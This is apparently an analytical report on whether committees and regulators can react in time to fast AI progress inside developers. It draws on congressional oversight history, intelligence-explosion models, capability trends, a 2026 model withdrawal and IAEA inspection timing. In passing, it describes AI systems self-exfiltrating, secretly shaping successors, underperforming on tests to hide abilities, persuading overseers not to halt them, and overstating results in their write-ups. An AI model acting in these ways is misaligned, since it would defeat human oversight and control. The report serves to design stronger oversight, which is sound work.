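In *Eyes on Spies*, Amy Zegart, a political scientist at Stanford University, finds that Congress oversees intelligence much less than other policy areas. She explains that members do so little between scandals mainly because the work doesn't help them much in elections. A legislator who spends years learning how satellites or secret budgets work can tell voters almost nothing about it, and few voters have a direct stake in the subject. Work on other committees gives legislators more to show voters for the same hours.

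The same incentives weaken the committees as institutions. Zegart argues in *The Roots of Weak Congressional Intelligence Oversight* that Congress itself caused the committees' limited expertise and weak power over the agencies' budgets. Rules such as limits on committee service have removed members just as they became competent. Members of other committees have also kept control of intelligence spending, so the specialists who understand a programme best often can't threaten to cut its funding.

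If Zegart is right, part of the deliberation time in these cases comes from electoral politics, and a different oversight design could shorten it. Full-time experts who never face voters would have less reason to neglect closed-door work and would not have to learn the subject after a scandal broke. Johnson's finding is more troubling for AI that a developer uses only internally. Congress needed press reports to prompt it to act over Angola, Nicaragua and Iran, but reporters are far less likely to find out about a model that never leaves the company.

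### Quick interventions that stay secret

The dates of these four operations are available largely because all four became public controversies, which makes them a poor sample. If a senator objected to a doubtful plan the day after hearing of it, and the agency dropped it a day later, both sides would have good reason to keep the episode classified, and it would never appear in a study of reaction times. The cases that do appear are disproportionately those in which private objections failed or nobody raised any, so the public record makes overseers look slower than they are.

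The Angolan papers contain a small example of such hidden influence. On 11 December 1975, the 40 Committee considered sending a U-2 spy plane to look for Soviet fighter aircraft. Colby warned that members of Congress "would throw fits", and the group put off the decision. His warning may not have settled the matter, because the group had other reasons to wait, including the cost of the flight and the lack of any sign of the fighters. Still, the prospect of an angry Congress counted against the flight before any overseer had heard of it. The public could learn of this only after the State Department (2011) released its volume on southern Africa, more than 35 years later.

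Kissinger described a similar mechanism when he told Clark's subcommittee that Ford would have reconsidered the whole operation if the first briefings had met determined opposition. He may have said this because it was convenient afterwards. If it was true, a few blunt senators could have stopped the programme within days in the summer of 1975, without a vote, and hardly anyone would know they had done it.

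Secrecy also hides failures. An abuse that no overseer ever discovered has no date of first knowledge, so it cannot enter the table either, however long it lasted. Including such cases would add to the time overseers lose because nobody tells them, but not to the time committees spend deliberating.

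## How quickly capabilities could change inside a developer

Congress took about six weeks to act over Nicaragua, which is fast for a legislature. Whether six weeks would be fast enough for AI depends on how much a developer's models can change in that time. Researchers have studied this question by modeling what would happen if AI took over AI research and by measuring how quickly current models are improving.

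### A model of AI that improves its own software

The most detailed public model of the process is Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden. Davidson also co-wrote *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, and much of the theory comes from the same small group, so its papers are not independent evidence for one another.

The simulation starts on the day a developer deploys AI that can do all of its research. Davidson and Houlden suppose that 30 AI systems replace each human researcher. Each system is as able as the person it replaces and thinks 30 times as fast, so the developer has 900 times as much research labour. Its computing power then stays fixed, so all further progress comes from software, which here means everything apart from the chips, including algorithms, training data and fine-tuning. Better software counts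 as more research labour, which in turn improves the software further.

Davidson and Houlden express their results in years of progress at the pace of the early 2020s. In one such normal year, effective compute rose about tenfold. Effective compute combines growth in computing power with improvements in how efficiently software uses it, and they attribute half of the progress to each. Progress from GPT-2, which mostly produced rambling text, to ChatGPT took three normal years.

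Davidson and Houlden first estimated how much 900 times the labour would speed up software progress. The speed-up is far less than 900 times, because researchers working in parallel duplicate work and must share the same computers for experiments. In a simple economic formula, having 30 times as many researchers makes progress 2.8 times as fast, and having them think 30 times as fast multiplies that by 5.5, for a total of about 15. Survey answers from five AI researchers imply about 10. Davidson and Houlden settled on a range from 2 to 32, with a median of 8. They stayed below most of the estimates because earlier AI systems would already have found the easiest improvements.

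This initial speed-up accounts for most of the milder forecast. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled in quality every three months. A doubling here means any improvement as useful as running twice as many AI researchers. At eight times that pace, software quality would double every 11 days. Three normal years of overall progress equal six years of software progress, or 24 doublings, which would take about nine months at that rate. Ten normal years need 80 doublings, which would take two and a half years unless the pace kept rising.

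Whether it keeps rising depends on the returns to research, which the model represents as r: the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Each doubling time follows from the one before:

next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

Here p measures how strongly the pace responds to extra researchers working in parallel, and its median is 0.3. If r is 2.4, each doubling takes 11% less time than the last. If r is 0.6, each takes 15% longer than the last, and if r is 1, every doubling takes the same time.

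Davidson and Houlden estimate r from an image recognition study by Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress. Epoch found that training efficiency doubled 1.4 times for every doubling in the number of researchers. Davidson and Houlden then adjust this figure for ways automated research would differ.

| Step in the estimate | r after this step |
|---|---|
| Image recognition, as Epoch measured it | 1.4 |
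| More efficient training also makes each AI researcher more capable | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after the main training | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers cannot move to larger machines, where new methods become useful | 1.7 |
| Improvements become harder to find by 2030 | 1.2 |

The estimated range for r around this median is 0.4 to 3.6, which implies a chance of about 60% that progress accelerates after the initial speed-up. The adjustments are based mostly on judgement. Leaving out either of the two that raise r would bring the final estimate below 1, so progress would slow instead.

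The model also needs an estimate of how much software can still improve, because r must fall to zero as software approaches the best that any program could do. A human learns with roughly 10^24 computing operations over a lifetime. If training the first fully automated researcher takes 10^28, matching human efficiency would be a 10,000-fold gain. Davidson and Houlden widen this to between two and six factors of ten, then add another four to ten for going beyond human efficiency, because brains learn from poor data and under biological constraints. The total is 6 to 16 factors of ten, or 6 to 16 years of progress at the normal pace. They consider this their most uncertain input, and nobody has yet observed efficiency gains nearly that large.

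Since r falls steadily as software approaches its limit, a starting value of 1.2 drops below 1 a sixth of the way there. With median inputs, software progress therefore accelerates slightly for a while and then slows down. Rapid progress in that case comes almost entirely from the initial speed-up, and runaway progress requires a higher r and more distant limits.

Davidson and Houlden ran the simulation many times with inputs drawn at random from these ranges. In about 60% of the runs, three or more years of normal progress happened in one year, and in about 20%, ten or more did. In about 40% of the runs, three years of normal progress happened in four months, and in about 10%, ten years did. They wrote that the exact figures were "obviously not to be trusted", but they were more confident that progress could easily run at three times its normal pace for a year, might exceed ten times, and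 would not reach thirty times without a fundamentally new kind of AI.

Some of the simulation's assumptions make the forecast too slow and others too fast. A real developer would keep buying chips, which would add to progress. It might also pause to check that its new models were safe, but the simulation leaves out all pauses, including the waiting periods that some people want governments to impose. A second version, in which AI's contribution grows gradually over five years, raises the chance of ten years of progress in one year from about 20% to 32%, mainly because it uses more favourable values for r and for the limits.

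### Experiments and training runs

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, published a few months before the simulation, Eth and Davidson (2025) examined two physical constraints that might slow this loop. One is the computing power that experiments require. Researchers have to test new training methods, and the historical estimates of r all come from years when computing power grew quickly, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from larger and more numerous experiments. If so, a huge AI workforce with a fixed stock of chips would spend most of its time waiting for results.

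Eth and Davidson reply that better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. Small experiments can also predict the results of large ones: OpenAI forecast some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. AI researchers could check an experiment for errors before it starts and stop it once the answer is clear. They could also focus on prompting and the tools around a finished model, which take little computing power to test. But Eth and Davidson concede that experiments using little computing power help less if only those close to the size of the leading models are informative. Allowing for fixed hardware, they lowered their estimate of r from between 1 and 4 to between 0.5 and 2, and put the chance of a self-accelerating loop at 30% to 60%.

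Some methods help only in large training runs. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives an invented example of a design that might make a small training run 10% more efficient and a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. Researchers who could not increase the size of their runs would stop finding such gains. Davidson expects this to slow a software intelligence explosion only a little, given how companies probably measure their progress, and has asked companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

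The other constraint is the months it takes to train each new leading model. Eth and Davidson answer that a developer can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next run. After a 30-fold gain, for instance, it could cut the training time to a third and still have a tenfold gain left for making the model stronger. If every run takes a fraction k of the time of the one before, the total time for any number of runs stays below a fixed limit:

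total time = time of first run ÷ (1 − k)

If the first training run takes two months and each later run takes k times as long as the one before, total training time approaches a limit of eight months with k = 0.75 and twenty months with k = 0.9. On this argument, training time would delay an explosion but not prevent it. The argument is weaker than it looks, though, because with k = 0.75 the twenty-first run would have to finish in under five hours.

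Eth and Davidson report an estimate that training time makes the rise from full automation to strongly superhuman AI take one to three times as long. Adding successively shorter training runs to the Forethought simulation hardly changed its results, partly because the initial speed-up in the main version already accounted for training time.

### What tests of public models show

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has the best-known measure of how fast their abilities are growing. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need. People usually quote the horizon for 50% reliability.

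Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that this horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or tenfold a year. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. At this rate, the best public models a year from now would manage tasks of about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. On the first version of the measure, the horizon doubled more slowly, about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, according to METR (2026).

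How fast METR's time horizons are doubling is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), recalculated the trend while allowing for errors in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Good human times are scarce for long tasks. In January 2026, METR had measured them for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and had estimated the rest.

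Multiplying task length by the same factor is also harder at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally hard for AI. A tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier for a model than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with each doubling of task length, so this unevenness affects the older part of the trend more than the current part.

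The tasks in the main trend are mostly software problems with answers that a computer can check. Research also requires judgement about which questions to pursue. To test some of that judgement, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI has found a similar limit in its own data. Three measures on which it detected acceleration come mainly from programming and mathematics, where developers can train models by automatically rewarding correct answers. Progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much.

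The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that the METR trend greatly exaggerates what AI can do in a real workplace. Naam compared extrapolations from the trend with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations imply. Unlike a constant gap, slower growth would mean that capabilities are changing more slowly than the trend suggests, although four months is a short period from which to judge.

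Epoch AI has tested more directly whether AI can do research unaided. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that the models had never seen. In the human method, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The models' write-ups overstated the results.

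This is evidence against full automation having already arrived, although the test covers a single invention. It is weaker evidence about how fast a company can go while people still choose the direction. The *Technical primer*, a November 2026 guide from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes AI agents as currently writing code, running experiments and sometimes proposing ideas, while people set the priorities and judge which results to follow up.

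### Progress inside Anthropic

Outsiders have only once looked closely at how much this division of work speeds up a leading developer. In 2026, Anthropic gave METR internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and let it interview staff. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, that anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

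Doubling the pace of overall progress takes a much larger increase in research labour, as Ajeya Cotra calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Computing power contributes to progress too, so software must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Experiments also limit how fast software improves, so research labour must have grown by roughly the square of that factor, or four to nine times. The easiest improvements have already been made, which pushes the figure towards ten. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about twelve.

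The public cannot check most of this evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help competitors. Much of it also had several plausible interpretations. The main published measure is Anthropic's own version of an Epoch index that combines many benchmarks into one scale.

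Karthik Tadepalli disputes how much of the acceleration AI has caused. A company whose researchers suddenly work faster has good reason to give them more computing power, and Tadepalli calculates in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026) that accounting for this reduces AI's share to less than half. The added computing power also matters for the argument about experiments. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Davidson reasons that if extra labour alone doubled the pace, the strongest bottleneck theories must be wrong, since they predict that more researchers barely help unless computing power also grows faster. If Anthropic did give its researchers much more computing power, that partly explains why they avoided the bottleneck. Davidson still considers a later bottleneck plausible and thinks the loop "could go either way".

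In September, before METR reported, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors (Amodei, 2026). Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and talk of rapid progress can attract investors, but Amodei used the claim to argue for slowing development. METR's assessment supports the claim for Anthropic, though METR dates the faster pace from October 2025.

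Anthropic's formal threshold for this kind of change is progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research, with AI plausibly the cause. In early November it told investors it "may imminently meet" the threshold. After reading METR's report, Cotra thought Anthropic had already crossed it. Even people with good access to the data can disagree for a while about whether progress has doubled, because the measurements are noisy and it takes several models to establish a trend.

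### How long models stay out of sight

People who see only public models learn of a change in pace even later. According to IFP, a think tank in Washington, Epoch's independent benchmarks showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz offers an explanation in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026): Anthropic's public models alone fit a pattern in which capabilities jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise grew at the old rate, but the pattern no longer fits when the internal models in METR's report are included.

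*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, reports that Anthropic had Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. The paper says developers generally use models internally for weeks or months before any release, and OpenAI's six months with GPT-4 fits the longer end of that range. Staff may use early versions while a model is still in development, as Anthropic's did with Mythos, so the delay between first use and announcement can be longer than the published figure, and it never ends if the developer doesn't announce the model.

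The faster AI progresses, the more progress the same delay can hide. At ten times the normal pace, six weeks of internal use hides more than a year's worth of normal progress.

### Three cases

The evidence supports three rates of change worth testing an overseer against. The table gives each as years of progress at the normal rate, assuming an even pace.

| Case | Progress in one calendar year | Time to make one normal year's progress | Progress in three months | Progress hidden by six weeks of internal use |
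|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's trend | About two normal years | 6 months | 6 months' worth | 3 months' worth |
| Three years in one | Three normal years | 4 months | 9 months' worth | 4 months' worth |
| Ten years in one | Ten normal years | 5 weeks | 2½ years' worth | 14 months' worth |

Today's trend has the most direct support because it assumes only that the pace METR measured continues. The 3.6-month doubling is about twice as fast as the older seven-month doubling, and METR's estimate for Anthropic is also a factor of two. These two comparisons are only loosely comparable, because they cover different years and METR has changed its tasks. The true figure for Anthropic could be as low as 1.3, and other developers may be slower. Even this pace may leave little time. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could take over the entire internet with a network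 of hijacked computers.

METR would not be surprised to find Anthropic already making as much as three years of AI progress in one year. The Forethought simulation puts the chance of progress at least this fast at about 60% once AI can do all of the research. Davidson expects such full automation to make progress two to three times as fast even if the feedback loop never accelerates by itself. Lifland and colleagues now expect full automation in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development. In a variant of their model by ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, AI is slower to learn which results will prove valuable outside the laboratory. This moves the arrival of AI that outperforms the top human experts from June 2027 to February 2029.

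The possibility of ten years of AI progress in one year rests on theory alone, and nobody has observed anything close to that pace. Software would have to improve at an average of twenty times its normal pace for a year, which requires a large initial speed-up, high returns to research and limits on software progress that are still far off. Forethought puts the chance of this at about 20%. It gives roughly the same chance to an intelligence explosion faster than the median forecast behind *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which automated research leads quickly to superhuman AI. The Epoch test suggests that models still lack an ability that such rapid progress depends on, but they are improving quickly, and a 20% chance is too large for an overseer to ignore.

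Most of this evidence points to AI changing over months, though people often talk of it changing "within weeks". A fast takeoff covering three normal years of progress would last just over three and a half months if ten years of progress happened in one. It would last about five weeks only if ten years of progress happened in four months, as in about a tenth of the simulations. The most worrying possibility IFP describes is faster still, with jumps as large as Mythos arriving every week or even every day.

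A developer's capabilities can also jump within weeks, even if the average pace of progress stays the same. A developer may train a model for three months and then move its staff onto it in a few days. In those few days, the company gains the full difference in capability between the old model and the new one. Anthropic's hacking abilities rose sharply in this way when it adopted Mythos, and the public did not know for at least six weeks.

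## Whether a committee could react before a decisive change

To be certain of acting before a decisive change, even when trouble starts just after a look, an overseer needs this condition to hold:

look interval + reaction time < warning window

The night watchman's hourly rounds do not meet this condition. The condition also assumes that the overseer can recognise the problem from a single look, which is optimistic.

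A body that fails the condition may still be lucky. If trouble is equally likely to start at any moment, and the window is longer than the reaction time but too short for certainty, then:

chance of acting in time = (warning window − reaction time) ÷ look interval

If a committee receives a report every 13 weeks and needs six weeks to act, about as long as Congress took to respond over Nicaragua, it can be sure of acting in time only if the window before the decisive change is longer than 19 weeks. With a 12-week window, its chance is (12 − 6) ÷ 13, or 46%. Weekly reports would make success certain with that window, because the committee would need at most seven weeks. With a five-week window, it would always be too late, even if its members watched continuously.

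### How quickly a report goes out of date

The same kind of arithmetic shows how far an overseer's information falls behind AI progress between looks. A quantity that doubles at a steady rate grows by a factor of 2^(look interval ÷ doubling time) from one look to the next. The length of task that AI models can complete, as measured by METR, now doubles about every 3.6 months. The table compares that pace with one three times as fast.

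| Doubling time | Growth in one month | Growth in three months | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 1.2-fold | 1.8-fold | 10-fold |
| 1.2 months | 1.8-fold | 5.7-fold | About 1,000-fold |

Suppose overseers learn in January that a developer's best model can manage 27-hour tasks. By April, the figure would be 48 hours at today's pace and about 150 hours at the faster one. At the faster pace, overseers would need monthly reports to stay as well informed as they are now with quarterly ones.

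These figures illustrate how outdated a report becomes, but they do not measure danger. A model might become ten times better at long programming tasks and remain easy to control, while a much smaller improvement might let another model copy itself out of a company's computers for the first time.

### Borrowing a rule from nuclear inspectors

The Senate committee reviews covert action quarterly by convention. Overseers could instead base the interval on how fast things can go wrong, as nuclear inspectors do. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that countries do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. Its 2001 safeguards glossary estimates the "conversion time" for each kind of material, which is how long a country would need to make it into the metal parts of a bomb. The agency also sets a goal for how soon inspectors should detect a diversion, and uses that goal to decide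 how often they visit.

| Material | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | One month |
| Fresh compounds of the same materials | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium, and thorium | 3–12 months | One year |

The conversion times are deliberately pessimistic. They assume that the country already has every facility it needs, has rehearsed with substitute materials and has built the rest of the bomb. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, finds the shortest estimate realistic, because in 1945 Los Alamos made the last uranium parts of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. Cochran is puzzled that inspectors still give themselves a month to detect a diversion of such material. In practice,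 inspectors visit less often than the goals require, because the agency is short of resources and member countries resist.

Cochran's most serious objection is that even the estimated conversion time is too short for a response after detection. The agency's staff must report to its Board of Governors, the Board must report to the United Nations Security Council, and diplomats must then put pressure on the country. The detection goals leave no time for these steps, so they fail the timing condition for every material in the table.

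Inspections may still do some good. Conversion times leave out transport and final assembly, so inspectors have somewhat longer to react than those times alone suggest. A government that expects inspectors to catch it within a month may also decide not to try. Fear of discovery might also restrain a company's managers, but nobody knows whether it would restrain a model pursuing its own goals.

The method transfers to AI only in part. Conversion times depend on chemistry and metalwork, and the IAEA printed the same figures in its 2022 glossary as in 2001. An estimate of AI's pace could be wrong within a year, partly because the systems under oversight help to set that pace. Inspectors also know roughly how much material a bomb takes (8 kilograms for plutonium), whereas researchers have not agreed on how capable an AI system must be to be dangerous. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*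 (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) also points out that an inspector at a data centre cannot find physical traces that distinguish a permitted computation from a forbidden one.

Overseers could still apply the same reasoning by estimating the shortest plausible time from a visible sign to a decisive change, subtracting their own reaction time, and checking at least that often. Suppose, for illustration, that a decisive change comes one normal year of progress after the first sign. That would take 26 weeks at today's trend, 17 weeks if three years of progress happened in one, and five weeks if ten years did. The table gives the longest interval between checks that would still work.

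| Reaction time | Today's trend | Three years in one | Ten years in one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 weeks, as over Angola | None | None | None |
| 6 weeks, as over Nicaragua | 20 weeks | 11 weeks | None |
| 1 week | 25 weeks | 16 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 1 day | Almost 26 weeks | About 17 weeks | About 5 weeks |

On this assumption, a committee that gets quarterly reports and reacts as fast as Congress did over Nicaragua is adequate at today's pace but too slow if three years of progress happen in one. Cutting its reaction time to a week would make quarterly reports adequate again at that pace. If the sign came only half a normal year ahead, quarterly reports would fail in every column. The result therefore depends heavily on how far ahead the sign comes, which nobody has measured. Still, the table suggests speeding up a slow committee first, because better information won't help it until it can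 act faster.

### The case that no committee could be fast enough

A pessimist might conclude that committees are hopeless for overseeing a fast takeoff. The argument has four premises:

1. A collective body needs weeks or months to act.
2. The warning window will be shorter than that.
3. Nobody can undo the decisive change afterwards.
4. No rule agreed beforehand can stand in for the body's decision.

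If all four are true, the committee will meet too late, find nothing it can repair, and have left no instructions that worked in its absence. If any is false, the committee might still be useful.

### Two models withdrawn within two days

Congress's record supports the first premise, but in June 2026 the US government forced a leading developer to withdraw two models in much less than a week. Anthropic had released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with extra safeguards against hacking, on Tuesday 9 June. Researchers at Amazon found a way around the safeguards and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes how the government learned of the problem almost by accident. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They suggested telling Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and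 Jassy did so the same day.

At least five other companies contacted officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The technology news site The Decoder reports that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross called a meeting of senior White House officials. On Friday they spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. At 1 p.m. the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down.

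The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone by about 10 p.m. The shutdown came no more than about a day and a half after the government first learned of the problem.

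Lutnick could act this quickly because the order used a power that the Commerce Department already claimed. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the order as an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs an export licence. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee that such letters do not need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, and that this one had no interagency review. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler also denied that the order was based on a phone call and said the government had assessed the risk itself.

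The case is therefore better evidence of how officials act when they already have a power to use than of how committees act. Cairncross's meeting shows that a group can confer overnight, but the order needed only Lutnick's signature. The officials also had time to prepare, because Anthropic had told the government several times when it planned to release Fable 5. The National Security Agency was already pressing for emergency export controls before the launch.

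The government's speed may have made its decision less accurate. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the threat, and that the technique had revealed only minor, known flaws that other public models could find. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read Amazon's research at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the response seemed "way out of line" with the research. A person familiar with the government's thinking blamed Anthropic for dismissing the problem instead of fixing it or pausing access. Lawyers also doubt that export law covers remote use of a model, and one of Anthropic's customers sued to overturn the order.

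On 26 June Lutnick exempted some trusted organisations, along with Anthropic's foreign staff, from the restriction on Mythos 5. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). If the order was a mistake, customers lost 19 days of access unnecessarily. That is a modest loss to accept for protection against an irreversible disaster, but several such mistakes a year would do much more harm and would make officials hesitate.

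None of this would have happened with a model that Anthropic kept to itself, because Amazon's researchers couldn't have tested it. Export control is also a poor tool for stopping internal use. The letter disrupted Anthropic's work by cutting off foreign employees, but American staff were free to keep using both models for research. To act as quickly on internal use, overseers would need a source of warnings inside the developer and a power designed to stop such use.

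### Overseers with AI of their own

An overseer who can give orders within hours still has to understand what is going on, which takes more work as development speeds up. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that if automation made development 30 times as fast, keeping up might take at least 30 times as many hours of human review. Overseeing a developer that ten people can follow today would then take 300 people, or ten with tools that make each 30 times as productive.

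AI tools could help overseers work faster, but the work that people still do themselves limits the gain. A model could read every log and code change overnight, compare them with what the developer has reported, and pass the few suspicious ones to a person. If a tenth of the review still needs human judgement, though, reviewers can never do more than ten times their present work, however fast the AI is. To reach 30 times, they would have to hand over about 97% of the review to the AI.

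Governments have also been slow to adopt such tools. *The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob, 2025) found that American job advertisements were four times as likely to concern AI in the private sector as in the public sector, and that the gap was growing. The Defense Department accounted for 70% to 90% of federal AI contracts, so civilian agencies were further behind than the overall figures suggest. Vaintrob blames scarce technical staff, complicated purchasing rules, old computer systems, strict security needs and officials who gain little by taking risks. Most of these obstacles would be severe for secret oversight.

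Government adoption of AI was already showing signs of improvement when Vaintrob wrote in April 2025. Civilian agencies disclosed more than twice as many AI uses in 2024 as in 2023, and agencies may have caught up further since. But overseers whose tools are one calendar year old are two normal years of AI progress behind at today's trend, and would be ten behind in the fastest case. Vaintrob also fears that a government that has waited too long could rush to adopt AI in a crisis, without time to test it.

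Another difficulty is that the most capable tools for checking a developer would often be that developer's own models, which could share the faults that overseers are looking for. A political dispute can also cut off access to the models. Before the June order, the Trump administration had already told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models because of a quarrel over military contracts. An AI oversight body would need secure access to models from several developers, and staff who had practised with them, before an emergency began.

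### How early the warning begins

The warning window starts, by definition, with the first sign that an overseer could have seen. The second premise would be easier to believe if the window started when AI takes over all research, but AI will probably speed up progress for some time before it can do all the research. METR dates the faster pace at Anthropic from October 2025, and Lifland and colleagues expect full automation in 2027. If both are right, the signs began at least 14 months before full automation. Even a body as slow as Congress was over Angola could do something in that time.

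Overseers can use the time before a decisive change only if someone collects the warning signs and passes them on. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes metrics for how far AI has taken over research and how this affects both progress and human oversight, with companies, governments and non-profit groups sharing the work of collecting them. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also calls for developers to disclose how they decide to expand internal use of AI, where AI influences important research decisions, and what incidents have occurred. Current reporting laws cover internal use so weakly that a developer's staff can see clear signs for months before any overseer does.

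A pessimist can reply that early signs are too vague to justify action. Faster progress suggests that something important may be coming, but not what or when. If overseers had halted Anthropic's research as soon as it sped up in October 2025, they would have given up more than a year of useful work to avoid a danger that had not yet appeared. If they wait until a model tries to copy itself elsewhere, they may have only hours to react. The evidence may also be misleading. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that new abilities can surprise a model's own developers, and that a model might deliberately do badly on tests to hide what it can do.

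This reply shows that a committee shouldn't expect months of warning about a specific attack or escape. The committee can still use the months of general warning to decide who may stop what, and on what evidence, so that nobody has to settle those questions in the few hours available to respond.

### What could be undone

Whether anyone could reverse a decisive change depends on what has changed. A model that can automate research is, at first, a program on its developer's computers. The developer can stop running it and go back to an older one. Staff would still know how to build it, but building it again would take time and a great deal of computing power, which a government could notice or restrict. So an overseer who learns a month late that such a model exists may still be able to act.

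Stopping the model gets harder as the company comes to rely on it. In *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, a developer puts its newest model in charge of cybersecurity. The people who might want to shut the model down then depend on it to protect the computers it runs on. If the model has also copied itself elsewhere or secretly shaped its successor, switching off the original may achieve little.

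Theft of a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, is much closer to irreversible. A thief can run the model on other computers, and Hastings-Woodhouse observes that stolen weights "cannot be unreleased". The theft might take only hours and come without warning. If so, a committee could not react in time and would have to insist on strong security beforehand.

Even so, theft would not necessarily decide the outcome, because a thief also needs chips to run and improve the model. In *AI 2027*, China steals a leading American model but still progresses at only half the American pace, mainly because it has less computing power. A stolen copy becomes outdated as newer models appear, but one that can break into hospitals' computers remains dangerous long after its developer has something better.

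A lead so large that nobody can catch up would develop more gradually. At ten times the normal pace, a company two months ahead of its rivals has a lead worth 20 months of normal progress. A government more powerful than the company could still force it to stop or share its technology. The lead becomes decisive only when the company, or an AI system it no longer controls, can defeat anything the government might do. No test would reveal that moment, so overseers who wait for proof will get it only after they can no longer respond. They would have to choose an earlier limit and accept that it might be stricter than necessary.

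### Rules agreed in advance

Work that worries a committee normally continues while the committee deliberates. A rule agreed in advance can stop the work first and let the committee deliberate afterwards. Hastings-Woodhouse develops this idea for a hypothetical project in which the US government builds human-level AI itself. A board of civilian technical experts would have binding powers under an act of Congress and the same access to people and data centres as on-site contractors.

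The project would need approval from a supermajority of the board at several points in a model's development: before the main training run, after it, before any internal use, and before any increase in the model's access to data, systems or computing power. Each time, technical teams would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step was safe. If the board couldn't agree, the project would have to wait.

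Any staff member who suspected an extreme and imminent danger could have a training run halted at once, without waiting for the board. The halt would go through a duty officer who had no contact with the model, so the model could not persuade the officer not to act. The staff member might have to justify the halt to the project's compliance and risk teams within an hour. If the threat seemed credible, the board and a senior government official would hear of it within several more hours. Only the board could restart the run, unless lower levels had resolved the concern. The President could also order a halt.

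If staff noticed a danger during training, this design would cut the reaction time to minutes. The board could then deliberate for six weeks over whether to resume, which would slow research but not let the danger grow. This is a serious objection to the fourth premise, because a rule can replace the decision to stop, even if people still have to weigh the evidence before starting again.

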